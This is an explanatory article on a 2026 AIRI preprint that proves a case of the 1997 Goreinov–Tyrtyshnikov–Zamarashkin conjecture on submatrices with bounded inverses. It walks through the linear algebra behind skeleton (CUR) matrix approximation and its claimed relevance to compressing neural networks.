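# The AIRI result on rebuilding matrices from selected rows and columns, and what it means for faster neural networks

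## What was announced in June 2026, and the mathematics needed to follow it

In June 2026 Russian news outlets reported that researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow had found a mathematical method that makes neural networks faster with no loss of quality. The newspaper Izvestia ran the story on 10 June, and other outlets followed the next day. The reports were based on a short paper by Richik Sengupta and Mikhail Pautov, *On the submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv on 7 April 2026 and had revised by 16 April. The paper proves a theorem about matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and does not mention neural networks.

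AIRI describes itself as a scientific non-profit organisation, with 266 employees in 36 research groups. Its chief executive, Ivan Oseledets, is also dean of the Faculty of Artificial Intelligence at Moscow State University, according to Startup Village's *Ivan Oseledets*. The institute works closely with the Russian bank Sberbank. *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025*, a summary from an industry alliance, describes AIRI as the bank's research partner and credits the two with 440 scientific papers in 2025.

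Sengupta and Pautov give no affiliations in the paper. Press reports describe Pautov as a senior researcher at AIRI. Sengupta held a similar post there in 2025, as well as one at Derzhavin Tambov State University, according to the author note in *On the dependence of a fixed point* (2025), a paper on abstract notions of distance. Their earlier work covers different subjects. The MaRDI portal's *Richik Sengupta* page lists more papers like that one, along with papers on tensor networks and quantum optimisation. Math-Net.Ru's *Pautov, Mikhail Aleksandrovich* page lists papers on inputs that fool neural networks and on making a trained network forget some of its data.

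### What the press reported

Izvestia published two items by Andrei Korshunov on 10 June. The summary of the shorter one, *Решение математической задачи ускорит работу чат-ботов и роботов без интернета* ("Solving a mathematical problem will speed up chatbots and robots without the internet") (Korshunov, 2026), describes a way to optimise neural networks without losing quality, based on the solution of a problem about restoring large tables of data from their key rows and columns. The longer article, *В краткие строки* ("In short lines") (Korshunov, 2026), has a headline about teaching chatbots and robots to work offline. Its description identifies the technique as skeleton decomposition and adds that it lowers the computing costs of search engines.

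The next day's reports, which drew on Izvestia, added some mathematical detail. According to Ferra.ru's *В институте AIRI нашли способ ускорить работу нейросетей без потери качества* (2026) ("AIRI has found a way to speed up neural networks without loss of quality"), the approach goes back to a conjecture by the academician Evgeny Tyrtyshnikov. Tyrtyshnikov, a specialist in linear algebra, formulated it in 1997 with Sergei Goreinov and Nickolai Zamarashkin. Ferra.ru reported that mathematicians had previously proved it only for "2×4" matrices, and that the new result extends it to tables with any number of rows. It also reported that Pautov expects the result to be useful for more efficient chatbots, search engines and recommendation services, and for compact networks that run without a connection to the cloud.

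The claim of a guarantee comes from the Pskov Information Agency's *Российские учёные нашли способ сжимать нейросети без потери качества* (2026) ("Russian scientists have found a way to compress neural networks without loss of quality"), in which Pautov says the principle gives AI developers mathematical guarantees that they can shrink large models considerably without a sharp drop in quality. The article's text weakens the headline's "without loss of quality" to "without substantial" loss.

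Sengupta and Pautov prove that any matrix of real numbers with n rows and two orthonormal columns has two rows that form a square block whose inverse has spectral norm at most √n. The technical terms come from linear algebra, and each has a simple meaning that can be shown with a matrix of two or three rows.

### Matrices and the layers of a neural network

There are two ways to look at a matrix. The first is as a table: a shop might keep one with a row for each customer, a column for each product, and the number bought in each cell. The second is as a map, that is, a rule for turning one list of numbers (a vector) into another. To apply the rule, one goes through the matrix row by row, multiplies each entry of the row by the matching entry of the vector, and adds up the products. Take

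$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the vector (1, 1). The first row gives 2·1 + 2·1 = 4 and the second gives −1·1 + 1·1 = 0, so A maps (1, 1) to (4, 0). In the same way it maps (1, −1) to (0, −2). A matrix with n rows and k columns maps vectors of k numbers to vectors of n numbers.

The second view is the one that matters for neural networks. A network is a chain of layers, and most of the arithmetic in a typical layer is this kind of multiplication. The computer multiplies the layer's input, a vector, by the layer's weight matrix, whose entries are learned in training. It then adds a fixed vector and applies a simple function to each number in the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If A were the weight matrix and the added vector were zero, the input (1, −1) would become (0, −2) and then (0, 0).

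Real weight matrices are far larger. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and multiplying it by a vector takes the same number of multiplications. Replacing the matrix with a close approximation that has fewer numbers to store therefore saves memory, and probably time.

### Rank

How few numbers a matrix needs depends first of all on its rank, the number of its independent rows. A row is independent of the others if one cannot produce it by adding up multiples of them. In

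$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 6 \\ 3 & 6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

the second row is twice the first and the third is three times the first, so R has rank 1. (Counting independent columns always gives the same answer.) The first row and the first column are enough to recover the whole table: the entry in row 3 and column 2, say, is 3 × 2 = 6. That makes five numbers in place of nine. The saving grows quickly with size, since for a matrix of rank 1 with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, 1,999 numbers replace a million. More generally, k suitable rows and k suitable columns are enough to rebuild a matrix of rank k exactly.

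Rank is sensitive to small changes. Changing the 9 in the corner of R to 9.01 raises the rank to 2. Measured data and trained weights are full of small irregularities like this, so a large matrix from practice usually has the highest rank its size allows. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the matrix is close to one of small rank, which could serve as a low-rank approximation of it. Answering that requires a way to measure how close two matrices are.

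### Singular values and the spectral norm

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (1, 1) has length √2, about 1.41. The endpoints of all two-entry vectors of length 1 form a circle, and multiplication by A turns this circle into an ellipse. The singular values of A, written σ1 and σ2 from largest to smallest, are the distances from the centre of the ellipse to its farthest and nearest points, and so the factors by which A stretches space along its main directions.

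For this A, the main directions are the two diagonals. A turns (1, 1), of length √2, into (4, 0), of length 4, so the stretch factor σ1 is 4/√2, or about 2.83. It turns (1, −1), also of length √2, into (0, −2), of length 2, so σ2 is 2/√2, or about 1.41. A stretches vectors in every other direction by a factor between σ2 and σ1.

Guessing the main directions is not practical for larger matrices, but there is a standard recipe. Swap the rows and columns of A to get its transpose, and multiply the transpose by A:

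$$A^T A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This new matrix maps (1, 1) to (8, 8) and (1, −1) to (2, −2). It only rescales these two vectors, by factors of 8 and 2, which are called its eigenvalues. The singular values of A are the square roots of these eigenvalues, √8 and √2, which match the stretches above. The rank of A is the number of nonzero singular values.

The largest singular value of a matrix is called its spectral norm. It is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, which makes it useful for measuring errors. When an approximation replaces a matrix, the difference between the two is also a matrix, and its spectral norm is the largest possible gap between their outputs for an input of length 1. For example, subtracting the original rank-1 table R from the rank-2 table with 9.01 in its corner leaves a matrix of zeros with a single 0.01 in the corner. The spectral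 norm of this difference is 0.01, so replacing the rank-2 table with R changes the output by at most 0.01 for an input of length 1.

### The inverse, and why a small singular value is trouble

The inverse of a square matrix is the matrix that undoes it. For A it is

$$A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & -1/2 \\ 1/4 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which maps (4, 0) back to (1, 1) and (0, −2) back to (1, −1). Where A stretches by 2.83, the inverse has to shrink by the same factor, and likewise for 1.41. The singular values of the inverse are therefore 1/2.83 and 1/1.41, or about 0.35 and 0.71. The larger of them comes from the *smaller* singular value of A. This holds in general: the spectral norm of an inverse (the "inverse norm", for short) equals 1 divided by the smallest singular value of the original matrix. If that singular value is zero, the matrix flattens some direction completely, nothing can recover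 what was lost, and there is no inverse.

The awkward cases are the ones just short of that. Consider a matrix with two almost identical rows:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & -100 \\ -100 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

The smallest singular value of C is about 0.005, so the norm of its inverse is about 200. For example, C maps (1, 1) to (2, 2.01). If a small error changes the output to (2, 2.02), applying the inverse gives (0, 2) instead of (1, 1). The error grows from 0.01 to about 1.41, a factor of about 141. Errors in the worst direction grow by a factor of about 200.

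Rebuilding a matrix from a few of its rows and columns involves inverting the small block where they cross. If the chosen rows are nearly copies of each other, that block looks like C, and small errors in the data can become large errors in the rebuilt matrix. A good choice of rows keeps the norm of the block's inverse small.

### Orthonormal columns and the selected block

The theorem concerns matrices of a special kind, with orthonormal columns: each column has length 1, and any two columns are at right angles to each other. (Two vectors are at right angles when the products of their matching entries add up to zero.) The letter U is reserved for such a matrix, with n rows and k columns. A good specimen with four rows and two columns comes from Nesterenko (2023), in *Submatrices with the best-bounded inverses*, which also contains the proof of the case that the press called "2×4":

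$$U = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{1/2} & \sqrt{1/8} \\ -\sqrt{1/2} & \sqrt{1/8} \\ 0 & \sqrt{3/8} \\ 0 & \sqrt{3/8} \end{pmatrix}$$

The squares of the entries in the first column add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and those in the second to 1/8 + 1/8 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1. Multiplying the columns entry by entry and adding the products gives 1/4 − 1/4 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the columns are at right angles.

A matrix like this never changes the length of a vector, so both singular values of U are 1. For example, U maps (1, 1) to four numbers whose squares are 9/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8, which add up to 2, the same as 1² + 1².

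Now keep only two of the four rows. The result is a 2 by 2 matrix, the selected block. Throwing away rows means throwing away some of the numbers in the output, which can shorten a vector but never lengthen it, and how badly it shortens the worst-placed vector depends on which rows remain. With rows 1 and 2, the vector (1, 0) keeps its full length and the vector (0, 1) shrinks to half. With rows 3 and 4, which are identical, the vector (1, 0) disappears altogether. There are six possible pairs:

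| Rows kept | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Inverse norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.87 | 0 | no inverse |

Five of the pairs have an inverse norm of 2, and one is useless. The theorem's bound is √n, which is also 2 here because n is 4, so no pair does better than the bound. Nesterenko singled this matrix out because it shows that no smaller bound could hold for every matrix with four rows and two columns.

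Sengupta and Pautov state that some block has an inverse with norm at most √n or, equivalently, a smallest singular value of at least 1/√n. This means one can always choose two rows to keep so that no vector shrinks by more than a factor of √n. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and two orthonormal columns, that factor is 100.

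## How a matrix is rebuilt from a few of its rows and columns

The rank-1 table in the previous section could be recovered by multiplying entries from its first column and first row. For example, the 6 in row 3, column 2 was 3 × 2. The product must also be divided by the top-left entry, where the row and column cross, but that entry was 1, so the division made no difference. If every number in the table were twice as large, the product would be 6 × 4 = 24, and dividing by the top-left entry, now 2, would give the correct 12.

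The skeleton decomposition extends this recipe to higher ranks. Take a matrix A with n rows and m columns, and choose k rows and k columns. Let C be the n by k matrix of chosen columns, R the k by m matrix of chosen rows, and Â the k by k block where they cross. (C and R no longer stand for the small matrices of the previous section.) Division by a number becomes multiplication by an inverse:

$$A \approx C\,G\,R, \qquad G = \hat A^{-1}$$

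This construction is also called pseudoskeleton, cross or CUR approximation, as *On maximum volume submatrices and cross approximation* (2019) notes. The U in "CUR" is the middle factor, here called G, not the matrix U with orthonormal columns. Some authors allow other choices of G, which changes the error.

### Why it is exact at rank k

If A has rank k and the crossing block  is invertible, C G R equals A exactly. The rows of an invertible block are independent, so the k full rows in R are independent too. Since A has only k independent rows, every row of A is a combination of the rows in R, so A = XR for some n by k matrix X of coefficients. In the chosen columns, the left side of this equation is C and the right side is XÂ, so X = CÂ⁻¹. Substituting this into A = XR gives A = CÂ⁻¹R.

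Here is a 4 by 4 matrix of rank 2:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its third row is the sum of the first two, and its fourth row is their difference. Choosing rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2 makes the crossing block the identity matrix, so there is nothing to invert. Rows 3 and 4 with columns 3 and 4 are a better test. There

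$$\hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -3/2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the coefficients are

$$X = C\hat A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -3/2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & -1/2 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of X adds half of row 3 to half of row 4: half of (1, 1, 2, 3) plus half of (1, −1, 0, 1) is (1, 0, 1, 2), the first row of A. The second row of X subtracts half of row 4 from half of row 3, which gives (0, 1, 1, 1), the second row of A. The last two rows of X return the chosen rows unchanged. Any two rows and any two columns of A would work, since all 36 crossing blocks are invertible.

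The saving is small here, with 12 numbers stored instead of 16. In general, the chosen rows and columns contain k(n + m) − k² different entries. G needs no extra storage because one can compute it from the crossing block. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 shrinks from a million numbers to 19,900.

### Why the choice of rows and columns matters

When the rank is exactly k, every invertible crossing block gives the same perfect result. The choice starts to matter once the matrix is only close to rank k. Consider the table

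$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.0001 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 1. Rebuilding it from its first row and first column gives 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 1 in the bottom-right corner, as it should.

If an error of 0.0001 raises the top-left entry to 0.0002, the same recipe gives 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0002 = 0.5, which is half the true value of the largest number in the table. An error of −0.0001 would make the top-left entry zero and the division impossible. Rebuilding from the second row and second column avoids the problem because the divisor is then 1. The top-left entry comes out as 0.01 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.0001, which is 0.0001 less than in the altered table, and all the other entries match.

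Both versions reproduce their chosen row and column exactly, so all the error is in the one remaining entry. That error is 5,000 times larger for the bad choice. In larger matrices, the equivalent of a tiny divisor is a crossing block that is close to having no inverse, like the previous section's matrix with two almost identical rows. *Error Analysis and Precision Selection for Mixed-Precision DEIM-CUR Decompositions* (Thanasis and Carson, 2026) cites Park and Nakatsukasa's finding that selecting some additional rows or columns can make the computation stable.

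### Rebuilding from rows alone

To bound the damage for a matrix of any size, it helps to begin with rows only and to know the best result that any method could achieve. The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies that benchmark. The previous section described how a matrix turns a circle of inputs into an ellipse. The left singular vectors are the vectors of length 1 along the axes of the ellipse, starting with the longest axis, and the right singular vectors are the inputs that land on those axes. The SVD writes A as a sum of rank-1 tables, one for each axis:

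$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \cdots$$

Here the u's and v's are the left and right singular vectors, and each product uvᵀ is the multiplication table of the entries of u and v. The first k terms add up to a matrix A_k of rank k. The remainder F = A − A_k has spectral norm σ(k+1), the first singular value left out, and no matrix of rank k is closer to A in this norm.

Put the first k left singular vectors side by side. They form an n by k matrix U with orthonormal columns, the kind of matrix that the theorem of Sengupta and Pautov is about. Let I be the set of chosen rows, U_I the selected block of U, and A_I the same rows of A. The approximation is

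$$A \approx U\,U_I^{-1}A_I$$

At exact rank k this is again an equality, for the same reason as before. Otherwise its error obeys a bound that Sorensen and Embree (2014), in *A DEIM Induced CUR Factorization*, proved in a few lines:

$$\|A - U\,U_I^{-1}A_I\| \le \|U_I^{-1}\|\;\sigma_{k+1}$$

The error is at most the inverse norm times the smallest possible error at rank k. This bound is the main reason to choose rows with a small inverse norm.

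The proof expresses the approximation as PA, where P is an n by n matrix. Given a vector of n numbers, P keeps the k numbers in the positions I, multiplies them by the inverse of U_I, and multiplies the result by U. Applying P to every column of A gives PA = U U_I⁻¹A_I.

P does not change the columns of U. Selecting the rows I of U gives U_I, and multiplying U_I by its inverse gives the identity matrix. Multiplying U by that identity matrix gives U again. Every output of P is a combination of the columns of U, so applying P a second time changes nothing. A matrix with this property is called a projector.

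Next, split A into A_k + F. The columns of A_k are combinations of the columns of U, so P reproduces A_k perfectly and the error comes entirely from F. Writing Id for the identity matrix,

$$A - PA = (\mathrm{Id} - P)(A_k + F) = (\mathrm{Id} - P)F$$

The norm of this product is at most the norm of Id − P times σ(k+1).

We still need the norm of Id − P, but the norm of P is easier to find. Keeping only k of a vector's n entries never lengthens it, and preserves its length when the other entries are all zero. Multiplying by U never changes a vector's length. Any stretching by P therefore comes from the inverse of U_I, so the norm of P equals the norm of that inverse.

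P and Id − P have the same norm unless one of them is zero, so the inverse norm bounds both. Since (Id − P)x is x minus Px, adding the lengths of x and Px would give only the weaker bound of 1 plus the inverse norm. For example, the projector that maps (x, y) to (x + y, 0) slides each point diagonally onto the horizontal axis. It stretches (1, 1) to (2, 0), a factor of √2. Subtracting it from the identity gives the map from (x, y) to (−y, y), which stretches (0, 1) to (−1, 1), also a factor of √2.

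Ipsen and Meyer (1995), in *The Angle Between Complementary Subspaces*, give the geometric reason. A projector moves points onto one set of directions along another, here onto the horizontal axis along the diagonal. They show that its norm is 1/sin θ, where θ is the smallest angle between the two sets, so a smaller angle allows a longer result. In the example, θ is 45 degrees and the norm is √2. Replacing P by Id − P swaps the two sets but leaves the angle between them, and therefore the norm, the same.

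*A note on the norm of oblique projections* (Andreev, 2013) gives another proof, a short algebraic one. Take any vector x that P lengthens, let α be the squared length of Px divided by the squared length of x, and set y = αx − Px. Since P(Px) = Px, the matrix Id − P maps y to α(x − Px). Multiplying out the squares shows that the length of y is √α times the length of x − Px. So Id − P stretches y by a factor of √α, the same factor by which P stretches x. The argument also works with P and Id − P exchanged, so the largest stretch is the same for both.

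In the altered 2 by 2 table, with k = 1, the matrix U is a single column close to (0.01, 1), and σ2 is about 0.0001. Choosing row 2 gives an inverse norm of about 1 and a bound of 0.0001. Choosing row 1 gives an inverse norm of about 100 and a bound of 0.01, which is also the size of the actual error. For larger matrices, the bound is often larger than the actual error. Osinsky (2023), in *Lower bounds for column matrix approximations*, also used inverse norms of this kind to prove lower bounds on the error of such approximations.

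Sorensen and Embree's argument works for any U with orthonormal columns, not just exact singular vectors, with the norm of A − UUᵀA in place of σ(k+1). The matrix A − UUᵀA is the part of A that combinations of the columns of U cannot capture.

### Using rows and columns together

The row-only approximation uses rows of A, but its coefficients come from U. The skeleton decomposition replaces those coefficients with columns of A, which adds a second source of error. This second error is why the small table could be off by 0.5 when the row-only error was 0.01.

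Mikhalev and Oseledets (2015), in *Rectangular maximum-volume submatrices and their applications*, bounded the combined error when G is the inverse of the crossing block. (This is the same Oseledets who heads AIRI.) One first chooses rows using U, then chooses columns by looking only at those rows. The k rows of A in R have their own matrix with orthonormal columns, an m by k matrix Q whose columns combine to give those rows. Choosing columns of A amounts to choosing a block Q_J of k rows of Q. For equal numbers of rows and columns, their theorem becomes

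$$\|A - C\hat A^{-1}R\| \le \|U_I^{-1}\|\;\|Q_J^{-1}\|\;\sigma_{k+1}$$

The second factor comes from a second projector, Π, which acts on rows in the way that P acts on columns. It reproduces the rows in R, and AΠ is the skeleton decomposition. Since PA consists of combinations of the rows in R, Π reproduces PA as well. Subtracting PA from A therefore makes no difference to the error:

$$A - A\Pi = (A - PA)(\mathrm{Id} - \Pi) = (\mathrm{Id} - P)\,F\,(\mathrm{Id} - \Pi)$$

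F now has a projector on each side, and each projector can enlarge it by an inverse norm. With the first row and first column of the altered table, the two norms are about 100 and 50. Their product times 0.0001 is 0.5, the error found above. With the second row and column, both norms are about 1.

Other choices of G can avoid multiplying the two norms. Sengupta and Pautov write in their conclusion that their result provides an explicit error bound through Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 of the 1997 paper. Tyrtyshnikov, Goreinov and Zamarashkin, who wrote that paper, had already proved two theorems of this kind in *Pseudo-Skeleton Approximations* (1995). There they start from a matrix A that lies within a distance ε of some matrix of rank k. For each n by k matrix with orthonormal columns, they consider the block whose inverse has the smallest norm. They define t(k, n) as the largest value of that norm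 over all such matrices. The 1995 paper already contains the conjecture that t(k, n) is at most √n.

Their first theorem states that k rows, k columns and a middle factor G exist for which

$$\|A - CGR\| \le \varepsilon\left(1 + \left(\sqrt{t(k,n)} + \sqrt{t(k,m)}\right)^2\right)$$

The proof avoids dividing by very small numbers. It takes the crossing block of the nearby rank-k matrix and inverts only those of its singular values that exceed a threshold τ, replacing the rest by zero. Let a and b be the inverse norms for the chosen rows and columns. Discarding the small singular values costs at most τ, which the two inverse norms enlarge to τab. Errors in the chosen rows and columns add at most ε(a + b). Where errors from both sides meet, G multiplies them by at most 1/τ, which adds ε²/τ. Finally, A was at a distance ε from the rank-k matrix to begin with. The total is

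$$\varepsilon + \varepsilon(a+b) + \tau ab + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau}$$

The third term grows with τ, while the fourth shrinks. The total is smallest at τ = ε/√(ab), where it equals ε(1 + (√a + √b)²). Replacing a and b with their worst-case values gives the theorem.

This G depends on the difference between A and the nearby rank-k matrix, which is usually unknown. The paper's other theorem uses a G computable from the crossing block alone, but the bound is then larger by a further factor of √(1 + t(k, p)²), where p is the smaller of n and m.

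Sorensen and Embree use another G. They replace each column of A with the closest combination of the chosen columns, then do the same with the rows. The error is at most σ(k+1) times the *sum* of two norms, one of the inverse of the chosen rows of U and the other of the inverse of the corresponding block of right singular vectors. Computing this G requires the whole of A, while the plain skeleton decomposition needs only the chosen rows and columns.

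Another guarantee does not use inverse norms. If the crossing block has the largest volume (the absolute value of its determinant) of any k by k block in A, then the error in each entry of the plain skeleton decomposition is at most (k + 1)σ(k+1). *On maximum volume submatrices and cross approximation* attributes this result to Goreinov and Tyrtyshnikov. For k = 1, the block of largest volume is the entry with the largest absolute value. In the altered table, that entry is the 1 at the bottom right. The bound is about 0.0002, and the actual error is 0.0001. The bound does not include the size of the matrix, but it only limits the error in each entry, and the spectral norm of the error can be larger. If every entry of an n by n matrix is off by the same amount δ, the spectral norm of the error is nδ.

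### Comparison with the singular value decomposition

Stopping the SVD after k terms gives the smallest possible error at rank k, so none of these constructions can have a smaller error. The table compares the guarantees for a square matrix with k = 2 and all inverse norms at most √n. Sengupta and Pautov's theorem ensures that suitable rows and columns exist.

| Approximation | Error at most | For n = 10,000 |
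|---|---|---|
| SVD, stopped after two terms | σ3 | σ3 |
| Chosen rows, coefficients from U | √n σ3 | 100 σ3 |
| Chosen rows and columns, closest-fit G | 2√n σ3 | 200 σ3 |
| 1995 theorem, G from the nearby rank-2 matrix | (1 + 4√n) σ3 | 401 σ3 |
| Plain skeleton, G the inverse of the crossing block | n σ3 | 10,000 σ3 |
| 1995 theorem, G from the crossing block alone | (1 + 4√n)√(1 + n) σ3 | about 40,100 σ3 |

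These are worst-case limits, and the result for a particular matrix may be much better. But they show how much the guarantee depends on the middle factor as well as the rows.

In exchange, the skeleton decomposition keeps actual rows and columns. In the shop's table of customers and products, a singular vector is a blend of all the customers, usually with fractional and negative weights, that corresponds to no single customer. A skeleton decomposition keeps the purchase records of a few real customers. Zeros in those records stay zero, which saves storage when most entries are zero. Thanasis and Carson point out that the factors of an SVD generally don't preserve these zeros, and can contain negative numbers even when the original table has none.

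Sorensen and Embree illustrate another difference with a cloud of points, half spread mainly along the vertical axis and half mainly along a diagonal. The singular vectors have to be at right angles to each other, so they cannot follow both directions. Two points from the data can follow both, and the pair that their method selects represents the cloud better.

The advantage in computing time is less clear. Choosing rows by their inverse norm requires U, which comes from the SVD, and someone who has computed the SVD already has the best approximation of rank k. Sorensen and Embree acknowledge that computing the SVD takes most of the time in their own method, and for very large matrices they propose a faster substitute that reads the data only once. Thanasis and Carson extended the error bounds to inexact SVDs and found that very low-precision arithmetic is often enough to select the rows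 and columns.

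## The 1997 conjecture and what was known before

Most of the guarantees in the previous section depend on t(k, n), the inverse norm of the best block in the least favourable n by k matrix U. Tyrtyshnikov, Goreinov and Zamarashkin (1997), in *A theory of pseudoskeleton approximations*, repeated their 1995 conjecture about t(k, n), and later authors cite the 1997 paper for it. The GTZ conjecture, which takes its name from their initials, states that every real n by k matrix U with orthonormal columns has a set I of k rows for which

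$$\|U_I^{-1}\| \le \sqrt n$$

or, equivalently,

$$\sigma_k(U_I) \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of columns. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows should have a block with inverse norm at most 64, whether the matrix has two columns or two thousand.

Nesterenko also gives a geometric form of the conjecture, which Igor Makhlin suggested. For n = 3 and k = 2, it describes a hoop of radius 1 hanging at some tilt in the middle of a room, with its shadow falling straight onto the floor and onto two adjacent walls. Each shadow is an ellipse, possibly a very thin one. According to the conjecture, at least one of the three ellipses measures 1/√3 (about 0.58) or more from its centre to its nearest point. Equivalently, the hoop's plane makes an angle of at most 54.7 degrees with the floor or one of the walls. For n = 4,096 the corresponding angle is 89.1 degrees, so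 the conjecture limits how close to useless the best block can be, but still allows it to be quite close.

### Cases that need little work

For k = 1, U is a single column of length 1. The squares of its n entries add up to 1, so at least one entry has absolute value 1/√n or more, and its inverse is at most √n in absolute value. The case k = n is even easier because the only block is U itself, which never changes the length of a vector.

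The case k = n − 1 follows from k = 1 by duality. A matrix V of n − k columns can be added to U to make a square matrix with orthonormal columns, whose rows are then orthonormal too. If I is the set of k chosen rows and J is the set of the other n − k rows, the blocks U_I and V_J have the same smallest singular value, because both values are determined in the same way by U_J, the rows of U that were not chosen.

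To see this for U_I, take a vector x of length 1. Since Ux also has length 1,

$$\|U_I x\|^2 + \|U_J x\|^2 = 1$$

U_I shrinks x the most when U_J stretches it the most, so the squared smallest singular value of U_I is 1 − ‖U_J‖². For V_J, use the fact that the rows J of the combined matrix are orthonormal. For any vector y of length 1 with n − k entries, this gives

$$\|U_J^T y\|^2 + \|V_J^T y\|^2 = 1$$

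Transposing a matrix does not change its largest singular value, and transposing a square matrix does not change any of its singular values. Therefore, the square of the smallest singular value of V_J is also 1 − ‖U_J‖².

It follows that t(k, n) = t(n − k, n). When k = n − 1, V is a single column, and the best choice is to leave out the row where V's entry is largest in absolute value. In the room example, V is the direction perpendicular to the hoop, and the best shadow falls on the surface most nearly perpendicular to V.

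The smallest case that these arguments leave open is n = 4, k = 2, which the duality only turns into itself.

### The block of largest volume

For other values of k, the classical guarantee comes from the block of largest volume. Choose I so that the determinant of U_I is as large as possible in absolute value, and form the n by k matrix

$$W = U\,U_I^{-1}$$

The chosen rows of W form the identity matrix. Each of the other rows contains the coefficients that express one row of U in terms of the chosen rows. Suppose some row u of U equals w₁ times the first chosen row, plus w₂ times the second, and so on. By Cramer's rule, replacing the j-th chosen row with u multiplies the determinant by w_j. (The other terms drop out because a determinant with two equal rows is zero.) Since the chosen rows have the largest possible volume, no replacement can increase it, so every w_j lies between −1 and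 1.

Multiplying by U never changes a length, so the norm of W equals the inverse norm. Let x again have length 1. The chosen rows of W return x itself and contribute 1 to the squared length of Wx. Each of the other n − k rows has k entries of size at most 1, so its squared length is at most k, and it contributes at most k. Adding these up gives

$$\|U_I^{-1}\| \le \sqrt{1 + k(n-k)}$$

In the 4 by 2 example from the first section, rows 1 and 2 have the largest volume, 0.5. The other two rows of W are both (0.87, 0.87). The bound is √5, about 2.24, and the actual inverse norm is 2. The norm would reach √5 only if the entries in those two rows were exactly 1.

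When k is 1 or n − 1, the expression under the root equals n, so the argument proves the conjecture again in both cases. For k between these values, the bound is larger than √n and peaks at k = n/2, where it is slightly more than n/2.

In *New Lower Bounds for the Minimum Singular Value in Matrix Selection*, Xu (2025) credits the bound √(k(n − k) + 1) to a 1992 paper by Hong and Pan. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a list of open questions from a Simons workshop, gives the slightly weaker form √(k(n − k + 1)), which comes from summing the squares of all the entries of W. According to Sun (2026), in *Selecting 2 × 2 submatrices with optimally bounded inverses*, the stronger bound is sharp for blocks of largest volume, so reaching √n requires choosing the block differently.

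Finding the block of largest volume becomes impractical as the number of columns grows. With 4,096 rows and two columns, a computer can try all of the roughly 8.4 million pairs of rows. With 128 columns there are roughly 10²⁴⁶ blocks, far too many to try. For general k the task is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard* (2025) reports that many other ways of scoring a selection also lead to NP-hard problems.

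A local search gets almost the same guarantee. It starts with any invertible block and swaps a chosen row for an unchosen one whenever this increases the volume by more than a factor of 1 + ε. When no such swap is left, every entry of W is at most 1 + ε in absolute value, and adding the squares as before gives a bound of √(1 + (1 + ε)²k(n − k)). With ε = 0.05, this is about 5 percent larger than the bound for the true maximum-volume block.

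### Averaging over all blocks

One can also prove that a good block exists without identifying it. For each block, one takes the polynomial whose roots are the squares of the block's singular values, then averages these polynomials over all blocks. The polynomials form an interlacing family, which guarantees that for at least one block the smallest root is at least as large as the smallest root of the average. Without such a structure, one can usually infer little about the roots of individual polynomials from the roots of their average.

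For two columns the average takes only a few lines. A block's polynomial is x² − sx + d, where s is the sum of the squares of its four entries and d is its squared determinant. Each row of U belongs to n − 1 pairs, and the squares of all the entries of U add up to 2, so the values of s add up to 2(n − 1). The values of d add up to 1, by an identity known as the Cauchy–Binet formula. Dividing by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives the average polynomial

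$$x^2 - \frac{4}{n}\,x + \frac{2}{n(n-1)}$$

and its smaller root is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(2 - \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{n-1}}\right)$$

When n is large, some pair of rows therefore has an inverse norm of at most about 1.31√n, while the largest-volume bound is about 1.41√n. Hong and Pan had already proved this result for two columns. Xu, who notes that their proof took two pages, gives a much shorter one.

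For general k, Xu proves that some block has an inverse norm of at most √(αk(n − k) + 1), where α is less than 1 when k is at least 2 and n is at least k + 2. But for large n, α is about 1 − 1/k², so the improvement shrinks quickly as k grows. The table compares the bounds for n = 4,096, using Xu's sharper formula for the three-column entry.

| Columns k | GTZ conjecture | Largest volume | Averaging |
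|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 90.5 | 83.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 110.8 | 99.2 |
| 128 | 64 | 712.67 | 712.65 |

With two columns, the conjectured bound improves on the best earlier guarantee by less than a quarter. With 128 columns, the improvement would be a factor of 11, but nobody has proved that case.

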